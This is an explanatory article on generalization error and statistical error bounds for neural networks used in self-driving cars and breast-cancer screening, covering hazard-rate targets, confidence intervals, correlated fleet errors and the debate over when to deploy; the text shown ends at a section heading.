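# Generalization guarantees for neural networks in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis

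## What generalization error is, and where cars and clinics meet it

Generalization error is the error a machine-learning model makes on cases outside its training data. In driving and diagnosis, the model is usually a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters that a training procedure sets using examples with known answers. Developers do not write the rule the trained network follows. They know how often it errs on the examples they have, and they want to know how often it will err on the streets and patients it encounters after release. Statistical learning theory relates these two error rates. Some of its results are guarantees, meaning upper limits on the future error rate that hold with a stated probability. Because errors in driving and diagnosis can kill, such limits would be very valuable there.

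### A pedestrian and a mammogram

A self-driving car must detect the people around it to avoid them. Waymo, which builds driverless cars, equips them with cameras, with radar for distance and speed, and with lidar, which times the return of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional picture. Software uses these data to detect pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, predict where each may go, and plan a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that combines the three kinds of sensor data over time, as part of a larger model whose outputs include the objects around the car. A simpler version is enough for thinking about error. *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, a set of lecture slides by Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues, uses one in which the input is an image and the output is either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".

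Breast screening is similar. Transpara is a commercial network that scores mammograms, the X-ray images that radiologists check for breast cancer. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, version 1.7 was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, over 10,000 of them of biopsy-confirmed cancers. It marks suspicious regions, scores each from 1 to 100, and gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that the manufacturer calibrates the examination score so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each value, with 1 to 7 counting as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate, and 10 as elevated. Someone must choose a cut-off to turn the score into a yes or no. A cut-off at 10 flags about one woman in ten, and a cut-off at 8 flags about three in ten.

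Counting errors also requires the right answers, which are harder to get in the clinic than on the road. A person can usually look at a street scene and label the pedestrian, but a woman with a negative screening may still have a cancer that is found later or never. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, therefore follows women for 24 months after a negative screening and counts the cancers diagnosed in that time as interval cancers. The measured error rate of a mammogram network thus depends partly on the length of follow-up.

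### Loss, two kinds of risk, and the gap between them

A loss is a number that records how wrong one answer is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Write $f$ for the network, $x$ for an input such as an image, $y$ for the correct answer, and $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the loss. The population risk is the average loss over all the cases the network will meet, if they come from one fixed distribution $P$:

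$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The empirical risk is the average loss on a particular set of $n$ labelled cases:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

With the zero-one loss, the first is the network's true error rate and the second is the share of those $n$ cases it gets wrong.

A trained network is normally deterministic and gives the same image the same answer every time. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, therefore treats the inputs as random. The population risk is the probability that the network gets the next image wrong.

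Suppose developers train a pedestrian-detection network on 10,000 images and it errs on 100 of them, an empirical risk of 1%. They then test it on a held-out set of 2,000 labelled images that they kept out of training, and it errs on 60, or 3%. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk on the training data. The developers can't compute it exactly because they don't have the whole distribution, but they can use the held-out set to estimate it as 3% minus 1%, or two percentage points.

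The gap between empirical risk and population risk comes from training. A network fixed before seeing the data would have no gap on average, because, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes, the empirical risk of a fixed model is an unbiased estimate of its population risk. Training biases the estimate by picking the parameters that do well on those same images. A program that only stored all 10,000 training images with their labels would have an empirical risk of zero and be useless on the next street. Training error therefore usually underestimates the error on new images, and the difficulty is in saying by how much.

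"Generalization error" has two meanings. Pai and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) use it for the population risk itself, while *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* uses it for the gap. In the example, the first is about 3% and the second about 2 percentage points, so a reader who sees a "generalization error of 2%" has to check which is meant. The terms "population risk" and "generalization gap" avoid this ambiguity.

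### The assumption underneath

These definitions assume a fixed distribution $P$, and nearly every theorem about them also assumes that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case comes separately from the same distribution. Gerchinovitz and colleagues split this into two assumptions for the pedestrian classifier: that the training images are independent draws from $P$, and that the images the car encounters in use also come from $P$. They call both assumptions strong.

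Independence makes a large data set informative. Ten thousand frames from a single drive show the same few pedestrians repeatedly, so a developer learns much less from them than from ten thousand frames from separate drives. The other assumption is that the data come from the same distribution as the cases the network will handle in use. It fails when that distribution changes, for example with a new make of scanner or the first snow of the winter, and this is called distribution shift. Some theorems relax one assumption or the other, but all of them need some assumption that connects the examples to new cases, because a finite set of examples alone gives no information about those cases.

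### Why one error rate is too few

Most women who attend screening do not have breast cancer. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, reports that the AI-supported arm found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women in the trial's first analysis. If exactly 6 in 1,000 women have cancer, a model that clears everyone without looking at any images is right for 994 of them, which makes it 99.4% accurate. Its population risk under the zero-one loss is 0.6%, even though it misses every cancer.

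Measuring sensitivity and specificity reveals it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it clears. The model that clears everybody has 100% specificity and zero sensitivity.

*Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports on women in an Australian programme. Radiologists had found 67 cancers from the mammograms, and Transpara gave its top score of 10 to 798 women. Even if all 67 cancers were among those 798, flagging every woman with a 10 would produce 731 false alarms and an accuracy of about 90%. Clearing everyone would be more accurate, at about 99%, despite missing all 67 cancers.

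Moving the cut-off trades sensitivity against specificity. With a lower cut-off of 8, sensitivity rises or stays the same, and specificity falls or stays the same. The same trade-off applies to pedestrian detection, where engineers tend to call sensitivity "recall". Most stretches of road are empty, and a false detection causes needless braking. Each of these rates is a population risk restricted to the diseased cases or to the healthy ones, so the limits on error rates described below apply to them too. However, each estimate uses only part of the sample. In a screening set of 1,000 women, sensitivity is estimated from only the 6 who have the disease.

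### A measurement, an estimate and a guarantee

Reports on AI systems often run together three sorts of statement that carry different weight.

The count of 60 errors in 2,000 held-out images is a measurement of those images and requires no assumptions about any others.

Adding a confidence interval to an estimate extends it to unseen cases. In the MASAI analysis of the first 80,033 participants, AI-supported screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 6.9), and standard screening detected 5.1 (4.4 to 5.8). These are detection rates, but intervals for error rates work the same way. If one repeated the trial many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. Many such intervals use approximations that become accurate only as the sample grows.

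A generalization guarantee, or bound, is a theorem with numbers put into it. Its general form is

$$\text{with probability at least } 1-\delta:\quad R(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a margin that one can compute from what is known. When a held-out set supplies $\hat{R}(f)$, the margin depends only on the number of cases and on $\delta$. When the training data supply it, the margin also has to pay for the fact that training chose the network with those data in view. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, give a typical version of this second kind, in which the margin depends on the training data, on $\delta$ and on the whole set of models that training could have returned, and the inequality holds for all of those models at once. Large sets of models make for large margins. If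 the right-hand side reaches 1, the bound is vacuous: an error rate is never above 1, so the theorem is true and says nothing.

Generalization guarantees overlap with ordinary statistics. An upper confidence limit on the network's error rate, computed from a held-out set, is a guarantee in this sense if it holds exactly at the actual sample size and not only as the sample size goes to infinity. Learning theory mostly adds guarantees computed from the same data that trained the network.

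### Two probabilities

For the 2,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of independent quantities, gives a margin of 3.0 percentage points at $\delta = 0.05$. The population risk is then guaranteed to be at most 6.0% with probability at least 95%. Setting $\delta$ to 0.001 raises that probability to 99.9%, but for the same network the margin grows to 4.4 points and the limit to 7.4%.

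That sentence contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The 6.0% is an upper limit on how often the network errs over the cases it will meet, and the 5% is the chance of drawing a data set that makes this limit too low. If a thousand teams each collected 2,000 images from the same distribution, tested the same network and computed a limit, on average no more than 50 of them would get a limit below the network's true error rate, because they happened to draw an easy set. No team could tell from its own data whether it was one of them. Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe a developer who sees one data set as betting that it is not among the unlucky fraction $\delta$, here 5%. In the framework's name, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, "probably" refers to $1-\delta$ and "approximately" to the error.

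$\delta = 0.05$ does not mean that the next patient has a 95% chance of a correct answer. The error rate is an average over all the patients who might come in, and a woman whose tissue is hard to read may have a much higher chance of a wrong answer.

A single clinic can also see an error rate above the population risk by chance. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, points out that a deployed system handles only finitely many cases, so its observed error rate may be well above its true rate. Even if every assumption holds, when a network errs on 3% of patients and many clinics each use it on 50, about one clinic in sixteen will see four or more errors, an observed rate of 8% or higher.

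### What an engineer means by risk

Safety engineers also use the word "risk", but they use it to refer to harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write international standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where harm is injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. The European Union's AI Act puts nearly the same definition into law, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. The probability in the ISO/IEC definition covers exposure to a danger, the occurrence of the dangerous event, and the chance of still avoiding the harm. For a car, that means how often people step out in front of it, how often the perception software misses one, and how likely a backup braking system or the pedestrian's own reflexes are to prevent an injury.

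Varshney objects that the usual loss in population risk is an abstract measure of prediction error that ignores harm to people. The zero-one loss is 1 for missing a child ten metres ahead and also 1 for a false detection on an empty pavement. One can write a loss that weighs the first error more heavily, and for a safety case one probably should, but the weights have to come from outside the statistics.

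Pai works through a case where the two risks differ widely. An aircraft taxis towards a no-entry sign, and a network looks for the sign in twelve successive camera images. The system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to fail in 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. From that limit, Pai calculates that the network may miss the sign in up to 12.4% of images. This is about 600 times the permitted failure rate, but the system can tolerate it because it needs detections in only half of the images.

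But the calculation treats the twelve images as independent, and successive video frames are not. Pai concedes this, defends the assumption only as a way to set the requirement, and says the finished system should be verified on realistic, correlated sequences. If whatever hides the sign in the first frame hides it in all twelve, voting does not help, and at the same per-image error rate the system misses one sign in eight.

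## The argument that an unknown error rate is itself a hazard

Whether missing one sign in eight is tolerable depends on how often aircraft meet such signs and on what happens after a miss. An engineer can work that out only with a figure for the error rate, and the figure has to hold in use as well as in testing. Researchers often give the lack of such figures as their reason for studying generalization. Tadipatri, Agterberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Convex Relaxation Approach to Generalization Analysis for Parallel Positively Homogeneous Networks*, call it "especially concerning for high-stakes applications such as autonomous vehicles, healthcare" and other consequential systems. They make the point in passing, on the way to a theorem about one family of networks. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

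1. A network's error in driving or diagnosis can cause serious harm that nobody can reverse.
2. All copies of a network share the same parameters, so an error in one car or clinic will recur wherever the same situation does.
3. Anyone deciding to deploy such a network needs an upper limit on the harm it may do.
4. An error rate measured on a data set, with no limit attached, does not supply one.
5. Deploying on a measured error rate alone therefore means accepting a risk of unknown size.

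The conclusion that an unknown error rate is itself a hazard follows from the need for a limit on that rate and the lack of one. This matters because the harm is severe and repeated. A music service's error rate also has no known limit, but a bad recommendation wastes only about three minutes of the listener's time.

### From an error bound to a hazard rate

Safety engineers can state the upper limit as a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate of a dangerous failure that a safety analysis accepts, usually per hour of operation. For hardware, they calculate the actual rate from the failure probabilities of the parts. Kaindl and Kramer propose treating a learned classifier the same way. Developers train it, estimate its error probabilities in controlled experiments, and compute a generalization bound, because the measured error may be lower than the true error. If the bound is too high, they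 add training data, especially edge cases and near misses, and repeat. Once the bound is low enough, the safety analyst uses it in the hazard analysis like a hardware part's failure probability, adds the chance that the computer running the network breaks down, and compares the result with the tolerable rate.

An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose a car makes $r = 10$ safety-relevant decisions an hour, and the network gets each one wrong with probability $p$. Other parts of the system, such as a separate emergency brake, catch most of these errors, but a share $q = 0.01$ gets through. Dangerous failures then occur at an average rate of $rpq$ per hour. If the tolerable rate is $10^{-7}$ per hour, the network has to satisfy

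$$p \le \frac{10^{-7}}{10 \times 0.01} = 10^{-6}$$

or at most one wrong decision in a million. A rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour means one dangerous failure in ten million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have one about every eleven months.

The pedestrian network from the previous section falls far short of this target. If each decision rested on a single image, its guaranteed error limit of 6.0% would allow 0.006 dangerous failures an hour, or one every 167 hours, which is 60,000 times the tolerable rate. Better theory would hardly help, because the 3% error rate measured on its held-out images is already 30,000 times too high. The developers would need a far better network, and would then have to run about three million independent tests without an error to show with 95% confidence that it met the target.

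Other researchers have also converted an hourly limit into a limit per decision. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) bases a component's acceptable error probability on the permitted rate of dangerous failures and how often the system uses the component. Its example is a component that estimates the distance to an object, and the calculation assumes the estimates are normally distributed. That is a strong assumption at such low probabilities. On a normal curve, one case in a million lies about 4.9 standard deviations or more from the mean, and developers have almost no data that far out to check the curve's shape.

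In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use fault trees to derive a target for the classifier from a target for the whole vehicle. Fault trees are diagrams that trace a dangerous event back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The classifier's target is a probability of misclassifying an input drawn at random from an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. They tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. For the vehicle's target, they suggest requiring the system to be at least as safe as a human or an equivalent system without AI, but they say there are no definitive answers yet on how to set such requirements.

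### Where the calculation assumes independence

The average number of errors per hour is the number of decisions per hour multiplied by the probability of error, whether or not the errors are independent. But if errors cluster, a fleet may go years without a dangerous failure and then have many in a week, so a first year without one is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if errors were independent.

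The factor $q$ needs more care. It should be the share of the network's errors that get past the rest of the system. If engineers measure it on cases where the network erred, they need no independence assumption. If they instead test the emergency brake on ordinary pedestrians, find that it misses 1% of them, and use that figure for $q$, they assume that the brake does no worse on the pedestrians that the network misses. Fog or a dark coat may cause both to miss the same pedestrian. If half of the network's errors got through, $q$ would be 0.5 and the requirement on the network would tighten from $10^{-6}$ to $2 \times 10^{-8}$. The voting in Pai's taxiing example has the same weakness.

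The bound on $p$ usually assumes i.i.d. data, and it has its own probability $\delta$ of being wrong. Suppose the bound is $p \le 10^{-6}$ with $\delta = 0.05$. Before the test data are drawn, the overall probability of an error on a future decision is only guaranteed to be below about $\delta + 10^{-6}$, or roughly 5%, because the bound can fail for up to 5% of draws, and $p$ could then be much larger. An analyst who wants a single probability for a fault tree therefore needs a $\delta$ as small as the target. This requirement is easy to meet compared with the rest, because in a test that permits no errors, the number of cases grows with the logarithm of $1/\delta$. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to $10^{-7}$ multiplies the number of cases by about five.

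Repeating Kaindl and Kramer's loop also makes a false limit more likely. If developers compute a new limit in each of ten rounds, each with a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that they stop on a false one could be as high as 50%. They can correct for this by dividing $\delta$ among the rounds. Kaindl and Kramer worry more that the added edge cases may make the training distribution differ from the one in use. They describe their use of the statistics as heuristic and concede that the bounds then available for deep networks were orders of magnitude above the measured errors. At least in 2020, no available bound was small enough to use in the hazard analysis they proposed.

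### How far the premises hold

No one disputes that errors can kill. Dong and colleagues point to several deaths from failures of learned systems in Uber's and Tesla's cars. But most errors do no lasting harm, because the brake works, or a radiologist notices the tumour that the network missed, or a false alarm leads only to a second examination and some anxious days. The premise therefore concerns the whole system, not just the network.

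Because the network is deterministic, every copy will make the same error on the same input. In screening, a second radiologist may see what the first one missed, but a second copy of the network will give the same mammogram the same score. How much this matters in practice depends on how similar the copies' situations are.

A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put many Waymo cars in similar situations at once. The cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, while the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, a backlog, and delays that added to the congestion. A commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School observes that some robotaxis were blocking others,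 and that such a jam may be difficult to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent. Many cars followed the same cautious rule at the same moment and overloaded a service they shared, without any network having to misread an image.

Correlation of this kind changes the spread of errors but not the average. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a particular error on any day. If the errors are independent, the fleet averages one a day and has six or more on about one day in 1,700. If they are perfectly correlated, the fleet still averages one a day, but all 1,000 cars make the error together on one day in 1,000, on average, and none make it on the other days. A limit on the hazard rate per vehicle-hour doesn't distinguish between the two fleets, even though 1,000 errors in one day could leave a city without enough ambulances.

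Shared software also means that one update can repair every car in a fleet. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company was changing its software to cope better with outages. No authority could do the same for a city's human drivers. However, each change weakens the evidence gathered before it. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that updates, new equipment and new areas can each undermine predictions from past driving, because an update may introduce a serious fault.

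Demanding an upper limit is a value judgement, and regulators do not always demand a numerical one. Under the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, an authority assesses the manufacturer's safety concept and audits its safety management. If the authority is satisfied with the results, the remaining risk counts as acceptable under the rules. One can also ask for more than a limit on total harm. Koopman imagines a country where all cars become autonomous and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Few people would accept that outcome. He would require a system to meet several constraints at once, including a crash record no worse than that of comparable human-driven vehicles and no substantial shift of risk onto an identifiable group of road users. A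 safety case on these lines would need a separate upper limit for each group, each based on less data.

The premise about measured error is the easiest to overstate. A measured error rate is not itself an upper bound on the true rate, but a simple calculation from held-out test results gives one, as it did for the pedestrian network. It is harder to show that the bound still holds on the road. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) lists among its open challenges how to link probabilities assessed on data sets with those in the real environment. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives an example from drone racing. A learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but after the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions won easily. Enough laps on the old course could have supported a tight and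 correct bound on the controller's failure rate there, but that bound would not have applied to the new course.

So the error rate can be unknown either because nobody has calculated it or because nobody knows whether the data represent the cases to come. A generalization guarantee removes the first problem but, in its usual form, assumes that the data are representative. Kaindl and Kramer suggest using a different distribution, or a different part of the model, for each context, such as a Californian highway or an old Italian city. They compare this to how a hardware part's failure probability varies with temperature. A thermometer measures temperature directly, though, while the car would have to recognise its context and could also get that wrong.

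### Drivers, drugs and ordinary software

Human drivers and doctors have no such guarantee. A new driver passes a short test and may then drive for sixty years, and nobody computes an upper limit on a radiologist's error rate before her first shift. The philosopher Alex John London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their skill at diagnosis and prediction and undervalue statistical methods that often do better. Streetsblog California's *U.S. Should Scale Autonomous Vehicles Thoughtfully, Not Slam the Brakes* (2026) cites a figure from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of 81% fewer injury crashes, which would suggest that driverless cars are already safer than human drivers. If they are, holding them to a stricter standard of proof keeps the more dangerous drivers on the road.

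This is a good reply to anyone who demands a guarantee in the abstract, but it leaves out what is known about people. No individual driver comes with an error bound, but American drivers as a population cause around 40,000 deaths a year, a figure that is based on an enormous record and changes slowly. An insurer or a health ministry can plan around that figure. Human errors are also less correlated than a network's. Snow and public holidays affect many drivers at once, but one driver's misreading of a junction does not spread overnight to everyone else.

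Koopman combines the two points in a thought experiment. Suppose a company proved that its car drove exactly as well as an average licensed 18-year-old. Society lets 18-year-olds drive because they are a small share of drivers, they improve within a few years, and others on the road compensate for their mistakes. Filling a city with such cars could make its roads more dangerous, even though each car met a standard the law already accepts for people. He adds that it is hard to compare self-driving cars fairly with human drivers. A new robotaxi with modern safety equipment, driving slowly in good weather, should not get credit for beating an average that includes drunk drivers and twenty-year-old cars.

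In medicine, the objection is that a treatment can work even if nobody understands how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without a settled explanation. Persuasive theories, on the other hand, have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials refuted this. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and retinol in people at high risk of lung cancer because the treated group had more cancers and more deaths. If a careful trial protects patients better than a plausible explanation does, it seems odd to refuse a diagnostic network because nobody can derive its accuracy from first principles.

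But the argument about unknown error rates requires only an upper limit on how often things go wrong, not a mechanism. A trial with a confidence interval supplies that limit for the outcome it measured, in patients like those it enrolled. The medical precedent therefore supports people who insist on testing and counts against those who insist on explanations or on bounds from the training data. It also implies restrictions like those in medicine. A drug is approved for specific uses, and by the same reasoning a network that reads screening mammograms should do only the task it was tested on. The analogy is weakest over time, because a tablet's formula stays the same after the trial, while a network is updated and used with new scanners. Patients outside the trial may differ from those in it, but this is as true of drugs as of networks.

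Ordinary software is a more awkward precedent, since it already controls brakes and radiotherapy machines. Kaindl and Kramer explain that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, assumes that rigorous enough development reduces the remaining risk from software to an acceptable level. They add that IEC 61508-3, a general standard for safety-related software, does not require a probability of failure, and that no practical method exists for finding one for new software. An informative annex to IEC 61508 does describe how to estimate it, but only from past operation of exactly the same software. Kaindl and Kramer acknowledge that they ask more of a learned component than these standards require of hand-written code.

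Requiring a numerical error rate for a neural network but not for conventional software is less arbitrary than it sounds, because the evidence available for the two differs. Reviewers can read a braking routine, trace each requirement to the lines that implement it, and correct the faults they find. They can't review a large network this way, because it has no lines that correspond to "a pedestrian partly hidden by a van". More importantly, even after doing everything properly, developers know that their network still makes errors, because they can count them on the held-out set. A rigorous process can support the claim that few faults remain in a program, but process alone can't establish whether a network with a measured error rate of 3% will have a rate of 3% or 6% in use. The objection does hold for the code around the network, since no conventional product meets a numerical requirement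 of this kind.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for proof of safety prolongs human driving. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report from the research institute RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled the effect of this delay on road deaths. They compared allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Across the conditions they explored, waiting led at best to a similar number of deaths in the long term, and at worst to more than half a million additional deaths.

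RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), a summary for general readers, describes two of the 500 scenarios in the model. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American miles after forty years. They save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect. Sales begin in 2040, the cars reach 80% of miles in thirty years, and they save an estimated 580,000 lives by 2070. Much of the difference comes from the twenty-year delay. The case for early release also depends on how the software improves, which Kalra and Groves expect to happen faster the more it drives.

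The argument still appeals to people now that self-driving cars have longer driving records. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust* (2025) discusses an opinion article by Jonathan Slotkin, who compares Waymo's results after roughly 100 million rider-only miles to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works.

Kalra and Groves compare release dates for a car that they assume is 10% safer than a human driver. A regulator has to decide about a car that may be 10% safer or 10% more dangerous, without knowing which. RAND's summary acknowledges that there was no accepted method for telling whether a car is safer than a human driver, and Kalra calls that the question still to answer. Their result is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but it gives much less support for deploying a car before showing any improvement.

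Early release also moves risk from later travellers to earlier ones. If the first cars turn out to be worse than human drivers, more people die in those years so that later travellers can benefit from the improvements. Lorenzo Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, asks whether this transfer is ethical and how anyone can predict the safer future. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object that advocates' estimates of lives saved draw attention away from other ways of making roads safer. Comparing early automation with late automation doesn't show whether the same effort would save more lives if spent on those other measures.

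Kalra doubts that the numbers are enough to decide the policy. She warns that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and so cause the greatest loss of life. She thinks the cars should probably be released when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Correlated errors make the risk of a backlash more serious, because one fault could cause several similar crashes before the company corrects it. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was president of the robotics company Nuro at the time, and states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

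Developers can also choose a limited release instead of a full release or a delay. Total harm is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure, so an operator can limit harm by limiting the hours of use, even with a poor bound on the rate. Streetsblog California argues for roughly this approach, with pilot programmes, public reporting and clear safety benchmarks. Suppose developers can show only that dangerous failures occur at most once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the tolerable rate in the example above. Fifty cars driving ten hours a day for a month cover 15,000 hours, so the expected number of dangerous failures is at most 0.15. With the same bound and daily hours, 3,000 cars driving for a year could have about 110.

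## Guarantees from data the model has not seen

After training a network, researchers can calculate an upper limit on its error rate from the number of errors it makes on a held-out set. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argues that researchers should report such a bound with their classification results. The calculation takes only a few lines, but collecting test data that satisfy its assumptions is much harder.

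### Two limits from one count of errors

The network no longer changes once training ends, so each held-out case is a trial with two outcomes, right or wrong. If the cases are i.i.d., the trials are independent and the network is wrong on each with probability $R(f)$, the population risk. The number of errors in $n$ cases then follows a binomial distribution, as Hsu (2023) shows in *Some uses of the binomial distribution*. This distribution depends only on $n$ and $R(f)$, not on the size of the network. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, stress that a low held-out error guarantees a low population risk even for a network large enough to memorise its training images.

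Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of drawing a misleadingly easy test set:

$$\Pr\left(R(f) - \hat{R}(f) \ge \varepsilon\right) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(f) \le \hat{R}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 2.7 points for the 2,000 pedestrian images. The 3.0 points given earlier come from the two-sided version, which replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(2/\delta)$ and also limits how far the true rate can lie below the measured one.

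The margin is the same whatever the measured error, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable case, an error rate of one half. A network worth deploying errs far less often, and its error count varies less. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, takes advantage of this. If the network makes $k$ errors, the upper limit is the rate $p$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have had probability exactly $\delta$:

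$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = \delta$$

At any higher rate, such a good result would have been even less likely. The two bounds differ most when errors are rare:

| Errors in 10,000 cases | Measured error | Hoeffding limit | Exact binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 3% | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 11.2% | 10.5% |

With 60 errors in 2,000 images, the exact binomial upper limit on the pedestrian network's error rate is 3.7%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 5.7%. There is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for a plain count of errors. It is more useful for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, where the binomial formula does not apply.

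André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested such intervals on 24 imaging tasks, with 19 models for each. They fitted a distribution to each model's results, treated it as the truth, and drew thousands of artificial test sets from it. For scores of how well a model outlines an organ or tumour, Hoeffding intervals were typically over three times as wide as the usual approximate ones. The Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true accuracy more often than the promised 95%, so it was also wider than necessary. Approximate intervals can contain the true value less often than promised, which is more dangerous. With only ten cases, "95%" intervals from the BCa bootstrap, a popular resampling method, contained the true accuracy about 88% of the time.

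### When the test finds no errors

With $k = 0$ the binomial formula reduces to $(1-p)^n = \delta$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n} = \frac{3.0}{n} \quad \text{at } \delta = 0.05$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications. If none of 50 patients had complications, the true complication rate could still be as high as 6%.

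Applying this rule to a target of one wrong decision in a million gives the three million error-free tests in the previous section's braking example. A network that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing. One with a tenth of that error rate still fails about a quarter of the time. Developers therefore need either a network far better than the requirement or a longer test that permits some errors.

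A test that allows one error needs about 4.7 million cases, and the developers have to decide in advance whether to allow it. Suppose they plan for three million cases with no errors, see one error, and then extend the test to 4.7 million. A network whose error rate is exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time, more than the 5% that the stated 95% confidence allows.

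### Ninety cancers out of a hundred

Suppose a network flags 90 of the 100 cancers in a test set. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, and the exact 95% confidence interval (2.5% in each tail) runs from about 82% to 95%. In a screening programme with 6,000 cancers a year, the network would miss about 300 if its true sensitivity were at the upper end of that interval and about 1,060 if it were at the lower end. A health service might accept 300 missed cancers but not 1,060, and the test result is compatible with both.

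Adding healthy women to the test set would not make the sensitivity estimate more precise, because sensitivity depends only on the women with cancer. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial network on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme, which included only 130 cancers. They measured a specificity of 81.8%, with an exact confidence interval of 81.2% to 82.3%, and a sensitivity of 83.8%, with an interval of 76.4% to 89.7%. The second interval is about twelve times as wide, roughly as expected, since the widths shrink with the square root of the number of women and there were about 170 times as many healthy women as women with cancer.

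By the same square-root rule, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many cancers. If the network in the example flagged 360 of 400 cancers, the interval would be 87% to 93%, or about 430 to 800 missed cancers a year. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a programme would have to screen about 67,000 women to collect 400 cancers.

Researchers can instead add known cancers to the test set. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* describes a test of two commercial networks on 1,000 mammograms, 400 of them malignant. Such a set gives valid bounds on sensitivity and specificity separately, if the cancers are a fair sample of those in the programme and not just the obvious ones. But it can make a positive result seem more reliable than it would be in the programme. If a network has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, 86% of the women it flags in the enriched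 set have cancer, compared with 5% in the programme.

### Small subgroups

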